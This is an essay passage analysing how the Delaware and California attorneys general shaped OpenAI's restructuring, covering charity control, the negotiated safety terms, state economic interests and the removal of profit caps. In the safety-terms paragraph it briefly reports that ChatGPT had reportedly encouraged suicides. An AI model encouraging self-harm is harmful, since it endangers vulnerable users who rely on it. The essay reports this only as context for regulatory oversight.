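The attorneys general won changes to OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the charity from control after "engagement and prompting" by the two states. Officials have an interest in taking credit, but even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, considered the outcome substantially better than the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

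The threat of a lawsuit probably mattered. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Asianet Newsable, California was prepared to sue but held back after OpenAI agreed to several conditions. Musk, by contrast, got nothing because he sued too late. The states had the legal power to sue and used it as leverage while OpenAI still needed their consent.

The states' pressure is only one possible reason why OpenAI changed its plan in May and left the charity in control. Musk's takeover bid may have been another, and investors seem to have cared more about removing the caps than about who had control. Campaigning by civic groups could also have contributed. In January, The Markup (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen calling for California to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay for control, which he had valued at $30 billion or more.

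The safety terms are better evidence of the states' influence. In the months after OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, the attorneys general negotiated a rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, a second director who sits only on the charity's board, and advance notice to California. Neither Musk nor the investors had asked for these terms. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and promised to enforce its safety mission.

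Investors' deadlines made a refusal by the states look damaging, but they also meant that every month of negotiation hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the states. A regulator with no deadline of its own can sometimes use the company's deadline as leverage in negotiations.

Economic interests played a part in California. The first condition in the agreement signed by the California Department of Justice concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state. According to Asianet Newsable, Altman told Attorney General Rob Bonta that he would neither leave California nor sue it if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Keeping jobs in California is a legitimate aim for a state official, but it does little for a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

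How much the states achieved also depends on what the final terms are compared with. Haar, a Justice Department lawyer, objects when merging companies propose a harmful deal and then offer a partial fix once the government sues. He wants courts to judge the original deal first and treat the fix as a proposed remedy. Otherwise, companies have little reason to offer an acceptable deal from the start. OpenAI may not have planned its retreat, but its final terms likewise look more generous compared with its December 2024 proposal than with its old structure.

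The states protected the charity's control rights better than its economic ones. They kept its power to appoint directors, which a later amendment could have restored fairly easily if it had been lost, but let OpenAI remove the profit caps, which would now be very hard to bring back. The charity received a large stake in exchange, and investors would have fought hardest for the caps' removal. But if regulators should be strictest about the changes they are least able to undo, the states should have resisted removing the caps more than they did.
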